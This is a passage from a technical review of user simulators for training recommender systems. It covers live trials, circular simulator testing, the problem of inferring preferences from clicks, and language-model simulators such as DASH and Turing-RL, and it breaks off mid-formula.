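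The trial compared a complete new system with a complete old one, so the gain could have come from the hidden policy, MAIL's method of imitation, reinforcement learning, or weaknesses in the existing recommender. Taobao's trial has the same limitation, since its supervised recommenders did not train in any simulator. To find out whether better imitation of people caused the improvement, researchers would have to train one recommender in a cloned simulator and another in an adversarial one, keep everything else the same, and test both on real people.

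### Testing one simulator in another

Both teams did compare recommenders from different kinds of simulator, but without real people. Shi and colleagues trained one recommender in a MAIL simulator built from a single day's data and another in a cloned simulator. They tested the recommenders in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later, and measured how much better each did than a random policy. The recommender from the cloned simulator lost its advantage faster and was worse than random after a month. But the later simulators came from MAIL, so they may have favoured the recommender that had trained in a simulator of that kind. (Shi and colleagues' description could also mean that they used cloning for the later simulators in the second case, and then the two recommenders faced different tests.)

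Shang and colleagues trained a recommender in each of their four simulators, then tested all four recommenders in two new simulators built from later data, one with MAIL and one with DEMER. The recommender trained in the DEMER simulator did best in both tests. Those trained in the cloning and GAIL simulators did poorly in both, and their performance fell significantly in the DEMER test simulator. No real driver took part, so this larger fall shows only that the two test simulators give different results, not that DEMER reproduces the real environment more precisely, as Shang and colleagues concluded.

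Tests like these are circular when the training and test simulators have the same errors. Suppose page A leads to a purchase 5% of the time and page B 4% of the time, but an assumption common to both simulators adds two percentage points to page B. A recommender trained in the first simulator will choose page B. The second simulator will also give page B the higher purchase rate, 6% against 5%, while real sales fall. Building the second simulator from newer data helps only if that data includes page B.

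Chen and colleagues' evaluation with fitted news readers had this weakness, as did InvRec's tests in Virtual Taobao. The practice is common because few academic researchers can run a live trial. *Plug-and-Play Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Policy Synthesis for Deep Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls its tests in Virtual Taobao "online evaluation", a term that usually refers to trials with real users. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) also simulates its online environment, and explains that real platforms are inaccessible and expensive.

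The choice of simulator can change the results. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommender through simulated conversations, reports the effect of replacing the language model that plays the user. One replacement improved all three measures of recommendation quality. Another improved the proportion of relevant products among the top 100 by 0.78 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of the first recommendation by 1.66 points. The comparison does not show which simulated user was most like a real one.

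### Live gains from cloned users

Two later projects trained recommenders on cloned users and tested them on real people. *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system for Spotify. Its user model is a supervised classifier that predicts, among other things, whether a listener will finish a song. The classifier was trained on listening sessions in which the songs had been shuffled at random, so the developers had unusually informative logs, as at Taobao. They report that scores in the simulator correlated strongly with results in live trials.

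However, the playlist system is not good evidence for reinforcement learning. The developers trained it with a user model that ignores the order of songs, because a more accurate model that included the order made training much harder. With the simpler model, the best policy is to rank songs by their predicted chance of being finished, so they expected reinforcement learning to do no better than this ranking in live use.

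*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that year, which tested a system developed at Pinterest on 40 million users of a video platform. The system's simulator is an ordinary supervised recommendation model, trained on 700 million sessions to predict whether a person will watch, save or hide a video, or leave. If the predicted probability of an action exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, the simulated user takes that action. These simulated users are cruder than MAIL's because they never take an action with a low predicted probability.

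The recommender's reward was the predicted probability that the user would save the video. A save on the next video counted for 0.75 of an immediate one, and a save four videos later for 0.32. Ben Ayed and colleagues compared this recommender with one that used the same kind of prediction but always chose the video most likely to be saved immediately. The table shows the effects of looking ahead.

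| Measure | In simulation | In the live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |

This comparison isolates the effect of training on simulated users better than the Taobao and Didi trials did, because both recommenders used the same kind of supervised model and aimed to increase saves. It is good evidence that such training can improve a recommender even when the simulated users are clones. The simulator predicted the direction of all three changes, but it underestimated the increase in videos watched by a factor of three. It overestimated only the gain in saves, which the recommender had been trained to maximise. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, but one trial cannot establish the cause.

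The design also kept the new recommender close to the existing model. Ben Ayed and colleagues started training from that model, and in the live trial the new recommender could only rank videos selected by an earlier stage of the system. They consider this conservatism an advantage, since rewards based on the existing model's predictions encourage the new recommender to make similar choices. Hsu and colleagues had set a similar condition for trusting their YouTube Music forecasts.

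### When cloning gets the direction wrong

The strongest evidence for adversarial training on real data comes from a related problem at a food-delivery company. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) describes a system that decides how much extra pay to offer couriers at different times of day. Human experts had previously set these allowances and offered more when couriers were scarce, so high allowances coincided with a low supply of couriers in the logged data.

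A supervised model fitted these data well but learned that higher pay reduces supply. A policy trained on it would cancel every allowance. The adversarial method, GALILEO, predicted that higher pay increases supply. Its training is similar to GAIL's and gives extra weight to data where the current model is unrealistic, even if those data are rare.

The researchers then collected data from randomised trials, in which the size of an allowance did not depend on how scarce couriers were. GALILEO ranked the effects of allowances sensibly on these data, but the supervised model did not. The test is not circular, because the responses came from real couriers. Cloning can therefore fail badly when the old policy reacted to the problem the new one is meant to solve, and an adversarial method can do better. GALILEO may still not have learned what couriers want, since predicting correctly required only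 the right relationship between pay and supply.

In live trials in six cities, a policy based on GALILEO raised the proportion of orders that couriers accepted within five minutes by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points compared with the existing policy. Nobody tested the supervised model's policy on real couriers.

### Comparing simulated and real effects

Companies have records of many past trials, which developers can use to avoid circular testing without running new trials. A developer can run the two recommenders from an old trial in a simulator and check whether the simulated difference matches the real one. *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight simulators based on language models, using one trial on a large Asian shopping platform where a new ranking policy had changed the click rate. Each simulator used the same two policies and the same pool of 10,000 users.

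All eight simulators predicted a change in the right direction, but its size ranged from 0.004 to 2.154 times the real change. The closest prediction, at 0.713, came from the researchers' own simulator, which they had trained on behaviour from the platform. A company deciding whether an improvement was worth the cost of a launch would get very different answers from different simulators. With only one trial, it is hard to know whether the same simulator would come closest next time. *AlignUSER* (2026) describes a broader check that compares simulated and real rankings of different strategies, using 55 past trials from a food recommendation platform.

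Past trials are still an easier test than training, because the recommenders in them had no opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors.

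## Can clicks reveal what a person wants?

The trials described so far measured purchases, completed orders and saved videos. A simulator can predict all of these and still be wrong about what users want. With inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a developer could use the inferred reward function as the recommender's goal as well as to simulate users. But many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and collecting more of the same data does not always narrow the choice.

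*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites Ng and Russell (2000) for the basic problem that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The maximum-entropy model removes only some of this ambiguity. It rules out the trivial answer, a reward function that scores every action equally, because a user with no preferences would choose at random and real users do not.

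### Different rewards, same choices

In the softmax choice model, only the product of the reward and the carefulness η affects a shopper's choices. If she cares about shoes twice as much as a researcher thinks but chooses half as carefully, her log looks the same as if the researcher were right. This rarely matters for a recommender serving one shopper, because doubling every reward leaves the order of the items unchanged. But it prevents comparisons between people, such as which of two shoppers cares more about waterproofing.

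*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains ambiguous about a person's rewards even with unlimited data and a known level of carefulness. One remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that adversarial IRL tries to remove. It moves reward from one step to another without changing the total. For example, one shopper gets a reward of 2 for choosing a good pair of shoes on the second page. Another gets 1.8 for reaching that page, nothing for choosing the pair, and −2 for leaving without it. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning the page and choosing the pair is worth 1.8 to both shoppers, and turning the page and leaving is worth 0, so they will make the same choices.

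Potential shaping is also harmless under a new recommender, but only if the bonus is for reaching the page with the good pair, not for turning the page regardless of what comes next.

Randomness in what comes next causes a similar ambiguity. Suppose a video app follows each swipe with a comic video or an alarming one, with equal probability, and logs only swipes and departures. If a viewer's behaviour implies that a swipe is worth 2, comic videos could be worth 4 and alarming ones 0, or the reverse, because both average 2 and the viewer can't tell which kind is next before swiping. If a new recommender then shows alarming videos 90% of the time, a swipe is worth 0.4 to a viewer who likes comic videos and 3.6 to one who likes alarming videos. The first will probably leave much sooner, although their old logs were identical.

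Skalse and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is almost unlimited. If a new environment changes the probabilities of what follows an action, the old behaviour is compatible with any average reward for that action in the new environment. Their proof allows the reward to depend on the next state. A researcher can forbid this, but the inferred reward may then include the old recommender's averages, as with the bonus for turning the page. The log does not constrain the reward at all for pages that the old recommender never showed.

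Logs from several recommenders can resolve much of this ambiguity. If c is the value of a comic video and a the value of an alarming one, the old recommender's log gives the equation 0.5c + 0.5a = 2. Suppose a log from the new one gives 0.1c + 0.9a = 0.4. The only solution to both equations is c = 4 and a = 0. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data from a single environment have similar ambiguities, and suggested combining data from several environments. The random pages at Taobao and the shuffled songs at Spotify added variety in a similar way. Varied logs improve predictions about new recommenders, but they don't show whether people want what they choose.

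### Wants and ways of choosing

The examples so far assumed a known rule that turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. In their model, an observer sees only a person's actions. Those actions come from a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which is the process, including any biases and mistakes, that turns those wants into actions.

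A shopper who always buys trail shoes may like them and choose well, dislike them and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and buy them out of habit. All three explanations fit her purchases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into choices) would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, we therefore cannot use the log to rule out any reward function.

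Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this preference does not help here. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Absurd explanations can be barely longer than that description. For example, one can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the highest reward. Taking the logarithms of a click model's probabilities and calling them rewards is close to doing this.

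A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that realistic explanations are longer, and their results depend on using a reasonable programming language to measure length. But they need few assumptions to show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants the opposite and acts against their own wishes.

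Unlike the ambiguity about swipes, this one would remain even if the log covered every possible recommender. It need not harm prediction, because the competing explanations all imply the same behaviour. The danger is that a recommender trained to maximise the inferred reward could provide the opposite of what people want.

Beliefs also make clicks harder to interpret. A shopper may turn the page because she enjoys browsing or because she expects to find a better pair. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) asked when one can describe a system as pursuing a goal in the environment it believes it is in. They showed that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. Most systems have several, even when the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs.

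Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what a person wants requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which wants are plausible or which ways of choosing are reasonable. Behaviour alone cannot supply these. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The designer of a simulator has to add them deliberately and can reasonably be asked to defend them.

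### Two readers of gossip

Two hypothetical readers of a news site, Nora and Tom, each click on a gossip story with probability 0.6. Nora enjoys gossip, while Tom clicks on impulse and regrets it. If not clicking has a reward of 0 and η is 1, the softmax model gives both readers the same reward for clicking, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Suppose reading a gossip story is actually worth 1 to Nora and −1 to Tom. If the site shows each of them ten stories, it can expect six clicks from each, so Nora gains 6 and Tom loses 6. A recommender that maximises either clicks or the reward inferred from them will treat the two readers alike.

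The site then adds a setting that hides gossip. Nora leaves it off and Tom turns it on. The fitted model predicts that neither reader will turn it on, because both seem to benefit from gossip. Its error about what Tom wants therefore leads it to predict his behaviour incorrectly.

A simulator could learn to predict Tom's use of the setting from later logs without representing regret. Anyone who treats the setting as evidence about a better goal has to assume that it reflects what Tom wants more accurately than his clicks do. That assumption is plausible, because changing a setting takes more thought than clicking on a headline. But Tom might have hidden gossip only because colleagues can see his screen.

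### Inferring a state of mind

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that cases like Tom's are widespread. Their example is a "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist crisps, so he buys only small bags. The pantry records that the crisps run out quickly and orders larger bags. It predicts what he eats very well, but he ends up eating more crisps than he wants to.

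They call a problem an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the data do not measure directly. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander can learn nothing from the time an echo takes to return without a physical theory of how sound travels through water. Inferring mental states from clicks likewise requires a psychological theory of how those states lead to clicks, and a larger log does not provide one.

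Kleinberg and Mullainathan's best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook in the United States. The algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed posts lower when the friend was of a different race from the user. A second audit, in India, found the same pattern for Hindu users' Muslim friends. Yet when asked, people valued posts from both groups about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they click on posts. Other differences between the two algorithms might explain this, but time pressure also seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment. These results support their explanation that the ranking algorithm had learned from quick, automatic responses that users would not endorse on reflection.

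They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They also acknowledge that psychology mostly lacks the mathematical models that inversion requires. But even a partial correction can help. Search engines, for example, improved their rankings by accounting for how a result's position affects clicks.

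### When longer visits are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents one such mathematical model, in which the user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q, and while it does, an item is worth v on average. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead. The impulsive side pulls the user into the next item with probability p, even when the reflective side has lost interest. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness".

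The average number of items in a visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the average net value to the reflective side is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the part that followed. A user who expects a negative net value does not visit. The table gives results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value |
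|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mainly holds interest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 7 |
| Mainly moreish | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Two of the rows average five items per visit, but the visits are worth 7 in one and 1 in the other. Exchanging p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged, not just the average, so no one could distinguish these two kinds of content from visit lengths alone, however many visits were logged.

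If a platform kept increasing the moreishness of its content, visits would grow longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest visits gives the user zero net value. The platform in their model wants to make people happy and uses visit length to measure their happiness.

The model does not estimate how often this happens on real platforms, and it leaves out addiction, in which past use changes later wants. It does not imply that moreish content is always bad, because such content may also be more valuable. Visit length is a good guide when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, but a platform cannot tell from visit lengths alone whether these conditions hold.

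### Asking people

The simplest way to add to the evidence from clicks is to ask users what they wanted. Users of the mainly moreish content in the table wanted two items on average and consumed five, while users of the content that held their interest wanted four and consumed five. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay and comparing that with how long they stayed. They also suggest comparing satisfaction with visit length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as visits get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. They warn against making it the goal to minimise regretted time, since a platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

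Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a platform need not survey everyone about everything. Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose using a small survey to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction for different kinds of people and content, then applying the result to the full log. They also suggest comparing kinds of behaviour, since finishing an article or commenting on it may be more deliberate than clicking. Less impulsive behaviour can still be a biased measure, though, and survey answers can be unreliable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can depend on question order.

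Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings as the more deliberate measure. They give each item a lasting value, e, which they call enrichment, and a temptation, t, both of which vary between people. A person chooses the item with the highest score

c × e + (1 − c) × t,

and bases a rating on

f × e + (1 − f) × t,

where the weight f is larger than c. In other words, people think more about lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it.

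Suppose c is 0.5 and f is 0.9. If gossip has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 1 for Nora, her choice score and rating score are both 1. For Tom, an enrichment of −1 and a temptation of 3 also give a choice score of 1, but his rating score is −0.6. Adding ratings to clicks can therefore distinguish two readers whose clicks look the same. This depends on f being larger than c, a psychological assumption that the clicks cannot confirm.

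A recommender needs to predict what a person will choose as well as what would be good for them. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, but later watched it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore aim for the enrichment people get from what they choose, including whatever they do instead if they reject every recommendation. This requires estimating enrichment as the goal and temptation to predict the choice, because training on a simulator that modelled only people's considered wants would lead to many recommendations that people didn't follow.

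Anwar and colleagues' method did better than recommenders that ignored temptation, both on synthetic data and on film ratings from MovieLens. But MovieLens doesn't separately record which films enriched their viewers, so the result depends on how the model interprets ratings. Anwar and colleagues also describe an experiment with Twitter (now X) users, who reported fewer negative emotions and more satisfaction with political tweets when the tweets were selected by their stated preferences rather than by engagement. This is more direct evidence that changing a recommender's goal can affect users, although it also relies on what people said about their experience.

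### Watching who comes back

Many users never rate anything, but all of them either return or don't. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a useful visit makes a person more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of a merely tempting visit soon fades. In their model, a visit at time t′ raises the rate of visits at a later time t by

α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(t − t′)).

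The first term represents impulse and the second usefulness. Each α is the average number of further visits that the effect triggers directly. Each β determines how quickly the effect fades, and β₁ is larger than β₂. Suppose both αs are 1, β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. One day after the visit, impulse adds 0.27 visits per day and usefulness adds 0.09. After a week, impulse adds almost nothing, while usefulness still adds 0.05.

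The values of α depend on what the user saw, so the method can estimate which content appeals to each side of a person by comparing how users return after different visits. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the data determine both sets of tastes. In tests on synthetic data, recommendations based on the estimated usefulness served users much better than recommendations based on engagement.

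The model separates effects that fade quickly from effects that fade slowly. Calling the slow effect "usefulness" is an extra assumption, and it can't be tested on synthetic users built to satisfy it. Someone may keep up a habit for years and regret it, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction. A recommendation can also be useful without bringing people back, as when a shopper finds the right phone charger and has no reason to return for another. Even if the label is wrong, the model could still help a simulator predict when people return, but the slow effect is a good goal for the recommender only to the extent that it reflects usefulness.

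### Looking for motives in a wider record

A shop sees only a small part of a customer's life. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives from screenshots of almost everything they did on their computers for at least four days. A language model turns the screenshots into factual observations, then groups observations that conflict or form a pattern and proposes a motive for each group. For example, someone might switch between three note-taking apps, spend an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandon a half-written outline. Together, these actions suggest that the person prefers arranging productivity tools to doing the work. The model then repeats the process on the motives it has proposed, looking for ones that recur across several days.

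Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. For revealing something important about the person, the inferred motives scored 1.17, compared with −0.37 for statements from an existing method that mostly reports facts. For accuracy, the motives scored 1.30 and the existing method 1.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, with only nine participants, the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

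In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI assistant might take for them on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This suggests that a broader record can help a system choose a better goal without making it less useful in the moment. But participants rated proposed actions without experiencing the results, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the motives predicted anyone's later behaviour, as a user simulator would need them to.

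The mistakes illustrate Armstrong and Mindermann's point. One participant's log contained both research and a lot of cooking with friends. The system correctly inferred that the two competed for his time, but it also inferred that the cooking was a problem, and he disagreed. His screenshots could show how he divided his time, but not whether he divided it badly, because that depended on what he cared about. He could correct the system only because the researchers had shown him its conclusion.

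## Do language-model users simulate intention any better?

A large language model can read a shopper's history and write a plausible reason for her next click, which earlier simulators could not do. It also has general knowledge from its training text, such as that someone who has just bought a phone charger rarely wants another. This could help a simulator predict responses to pages that no logged user saw. However, a plausible reason may not be the user's actual reason, and a simulator that writes good reasons may still respond wrongly to a new recommender.

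### Describing a user in words

A language-model simulator receives a written description of the user and the current page, and writes what the user does next. The description usually includes a profile and a list of past choices, and some simulators add a memory that changes during the visit. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) outlines several designs. Agent4Rec takes social traits, such as conformity, from real data and adds them to the profile. AgentCF gives both users and items written memories and adjusts those memories to fit logged choices. RecoWorld's simulated users tell the recommender about states such as boredom. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes two others, RecUserSim and SimUSER, which have separate modules for the user's profile, memory and actions.

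*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* reports that a trait meant to govern how a simulated user behaves can also change what the user seems to like, which distorts the satisfaction scores developers use to compare recommenders.

Calling a language model for every simulated click is also slow and expensive. *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having the model analyse each item in advance. For a film, the model lists reasons people might like or dislike it and reduces them to keywords. The simulator compares these with the keywords of films the user previously liked or disliked. If a new film shares four positive keywords with films the user liked and one negative keyword with films the user disliked, this part of the simulator predicts that the user will like it. The final prediction also uses a measure of similarity in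 meaning and a conventional model trained on users' histories. Developers can easily inspect the keywords, but these describe why people in general might like a film rather than why this user did.

*SimRec* supplies the intention directly. Its simulated user receives a written statement of the current need and replies to each recommendation by explaining what the product lacks. The simulated user is not told which product is correct, because simulators given that information tend to reveal it. It also has no long-term profile, since a simulator built around one may drift from the current need. This works well for training a shopping assistant on known requests, but it avoids the problem of inferring what people want from what they do. In one version, a single model plays both the shopper and the recommender, and training rewards both roles for a successful recommendation, which favours simulated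 shoppers who are easy to please.

### Fine-tuning on real choices

Without further training, language models are often poor at predicting what a particular person will choose. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a method called UserMirrorer to fine-tune small models on real choices from eight datasets. Each example contains a user's profile and history, a list of items and the item the user chose. For each example, a language model writes several possible decision processes, which describe what prompted the user, which item features matter and how the user weighs them, and end with a predicted choice. The small models then learn to prefer processes that lead to the real choice over those that lead to a wrong one.

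The simulator had to pick the user's choice from five items, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On seven of the eight datasets, fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of a small Llama model from 22.7% to 55.0%. The best commercial model tested, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 47.7%. But these datasets did not record what else the user saw, so Wei and colleagues had to supply the alternatives. The eighth dataset, from a news service, did record the articles shown. On that dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.9% to 34.0%, about the same as Gemini's 34.8%.

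When Wei and colleagues trained on randomly selected examples, adding the written decision processes did raise accuracy, from 25.7% to 31.4% on the news data and from 48.3% to 53.9% on the rest. This shows that writing reasons can improve predictions, but the reasons need not be true to do so.

The method also discards an example if none of the generated processes leads to the real choice, on the assumption that the choice may have been noise, such as an accidental click. But the language model probably failed to guess what some of these people wanted. Leaving out their choices could make the simulated population more predictable than the real one. UserMirrorer also has no option for choosing nothing.

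### Writing reasons for skipping an advertisement

*Beyond Action Imitation* describes DASH, a more ambitious simulator that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent presented in July 2026. DASH predicts whether a user will skip an advertisement, click on it, convert (for example, by buying something) or give negative feedback such as "Not interested". Before predicting an action, it writes a first-person account of the user's reasoning, called a "thinking trace".

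DASH's input includes the user's profile, details of the advertisement and 30 days of history. The history covers responses to earlier advertisements and activity in apps, games, videos, articles and searches. It averages 3.7 million tokens (short pieces of text), so DASH compresses it to keep the whole input within 32,000 tokens. DASH keeps only the category of items the user skipped, but full descriptions of those that drew a stronger response.

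Tencent's logs contain no record of users' thoughts, so the researchers generated traces to train on:

1. A large "teacher" model reads the input and writes a trace and a predicted action.
2. If the prediction matches the log, the trace becomes a candidate for training. If it does not, the researchers show the teacher the real action and ask for a new trace.
3. Another language model grades the traces, and the researchers keep those that score at least 80 out of 100.
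4. A smaller "student" model learns to reproduce about 4,000 of these traces and the real actions.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the student writes eight answers for each case, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

In the last stage, a correct action earns 1 point and the trace earns up to 1 more for quality. A language model grades the trace against a rubric. Form counts for 10% of this grade and content, including factual accuracy, for 30%. The remaining 60% depends on logic, meaning whether the reasons are coherent and support the predicted action.

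The table shows results on 1,000 later cases. The action score is a weighted F1 score, which falls when a model misses real instances of an action or predicts the action too often. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Version | Action score | Trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.2 | 89.1 |
| Teacher | 60.2 | 91.4 |
| Student after imitating the traces | 59.1 | 90.1 |
| Then rewarded for actions only | 60.6 | 88.9 |
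| Then rewarded for actions and traces (DASH) | 62.2 | 92.0 |
| DASH without the imitation stage | 59.9 | 90.8 |
| DASH without compression and prompt design | 51.9 | 89.2 |

The student scored slightly better than its much larger teacher. Rewarding the traces as well as the actions added 1.6 points to the action score, but only 0.1 points when the student had skipped the imitation stage. With 1,000 cases, sampling error could shift a score near 60 by about three points, although comparisons on the same cases are more precise. These gains are therefore weak evidence that better reasons lead to better predictions. The choice of input and instructions had a larger effect. An improved prompt alone raised the teacher's action score from 50.5 to 60.2.

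Most of the useful information came from users' responses to earlier advertisements. The teacher scored 37.8 without any history, 58.9 with the advertising history and 60.2 with the other activity added. The other activity alone gave 37.4, no better than no history. DASH therefore relies mainly on the kind of evidence that a click simulator would also use.

The wider record can still reveal a user's current need. One man's advertising history was mostly about furniture, but that day he had opened a travel app, watched a travel video and searched for routes. The teacher predicted that he would skip an advertisement for cheap flights when it had only his advertising history, but correctly predicted a click when it had the full record.

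### Checking the written reasons

The man probably clicked because he was planning a trip, but nobody asked him why. Three people graded 100 of DASH's traces using the same rubric as the language model, and their grades were similar to the model's. This suggests that the model can recognise what people consider a well-reasoned trace, but it does not show that the traces match what users were thinking.

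The second step of the training process makes this harder to believe. Suppose the teacher predicts a click but the log shows a skip. The researchers then reveal the skip, and the teacher has to explain it without any new information about the user's thoughts. Its explanation may be a plausible rationalisation. Grading removes traces with obvious errors, but a false explanation can be coherent and agree with every fact in the record.

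Nora and Tom, the two readers who click on gossip equally often, would cause this problem. A trace in which the reader enjoys celebrity news fits both their logs, even though Tom regrets his clicks. The rubric cannot correct this mistake and may encourage it, because it gives most weight to logic. Someone who opens an advertisement out of boredom or by accident may have no good reason, but DASH is rewarded in training for supplying one.

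Checking does not remove every unsupported claim, as another of the researchers' examples shows. DASH's first draft predicted that a user would click on an advertisement for a nearby dental clinic, and stated that the user's teeth had been hurting. A checking step rejected the draft because the record contained nothing about dental problems. The final version correctly predicted negative feedback, which the user had recently given to many other advertisements. But it also stated that the user did not currently need dental treatment, and the grader accepted this as supported by the record. The record does not establish this, since people with toothache do not always search for a dentist.

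A direct test would be to ask people, shortly after they skip or click, why they did so, then compare their answers with the traces. Testing DASH under a new advertising policy would show whether the traces help it adapt. The researchers tested DASH on later data and suggest using it in future to screen new policies before live trials.

### Imitation with a fixed judge

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user much as GAIL does, but with a fixed language model in place of the trained discriminator. Their method, Turing-RL, simulates what people write to AI assistants and in Reddit discussions. They did not test it on recommendation.

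The judge reads some of a person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's own, to 7, if the simulated one does. The simulator's reward is

(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, which favours neither reply, earns a reward of 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as substantially more human than the real ones. Unlike a GAIL discriminator, a fixed judge cannot learn to recognise such replies and reduce their reward, so the simulator can keep exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

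Wang and colleagues also asked people to pick the real reply from each pair. The table shows how often people picked the simulated reply instead, based on 600 judgements for each figure.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Then rewarded for matching the real reply's content | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Then rewarded by the judge (Turing-RL) | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

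A perfect imitation would score 0.5, because people would have to guess. On Reddit, Turing-RL raised the score from 0.41 to 0.50, but the reward for matching content worked about equally well. In chat, the supervised model was already close to 0.5. Turing-RL's 0.57 is significantly higher (p = 0.044), but it means people mistook simulated replies for real ones more often than not. The simulator may have learned to exaggerate what makes a message seem human, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

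It is also easier to make a simulated user sound like a person than to predict what that person would say. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the real reply's content the simulated reply captured, and one version of Turing-RL scored 4.7% in chat and 3.3% on Reddit. A short written summary of the person was about as useful as the message history for making replies seem human, but not for matching the content of the real replies. For a recommender, what a shopper asks for, such as waterproof shoes, matters much more than how she phrases the request.

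Turing-RL also writes its reasoning before each reply. It learned to do this from traces written by a model that had already seen the real reply, a weakness shared by some of DASH's traces. Wang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the simulator's reasoning resembles people's.

### Intent labels that contain the outcome

Developers often want to choose which kind of user to simulate, such as an easily frustrated shopper. In one common method, a language model reads each finished conversation in a log and labels the user, and the developers train a simulator to write the user's messages given that label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. The label depends on the whole conversation, including what the recommender used at the time did, so it may describe that recommender's performance as if it were a trait of the user.

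In their example, each user makes a vague request and the recommender suggests one of two products. 80% of users buy if it suggests product A, and 20% buy if it suggests product B. The old recommender suggested each product half the time, so half of the conversations ended in a purchase. If the label records whether the user bought something, the simulator learns that half of all users are buyers, and that buyers buy whatever the recommender suggests.

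A developer now tests a better recommender that always suggests product A. In reality, 80% of users would buy, but the simulator still makes half of them buyers, so the simulated success rate is 50%. A recommender that always suggested product B would also score 50%, although its real success rate would be 20%, so the simulator is useless for choosing between the two.

Tennenholtz and colleagues give a general formula for this error. For a particular conversation and label, each reply from the recommender multiplies the simulated probability by

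P(label | conversation before the reply) / P(label | conversation including the reply),

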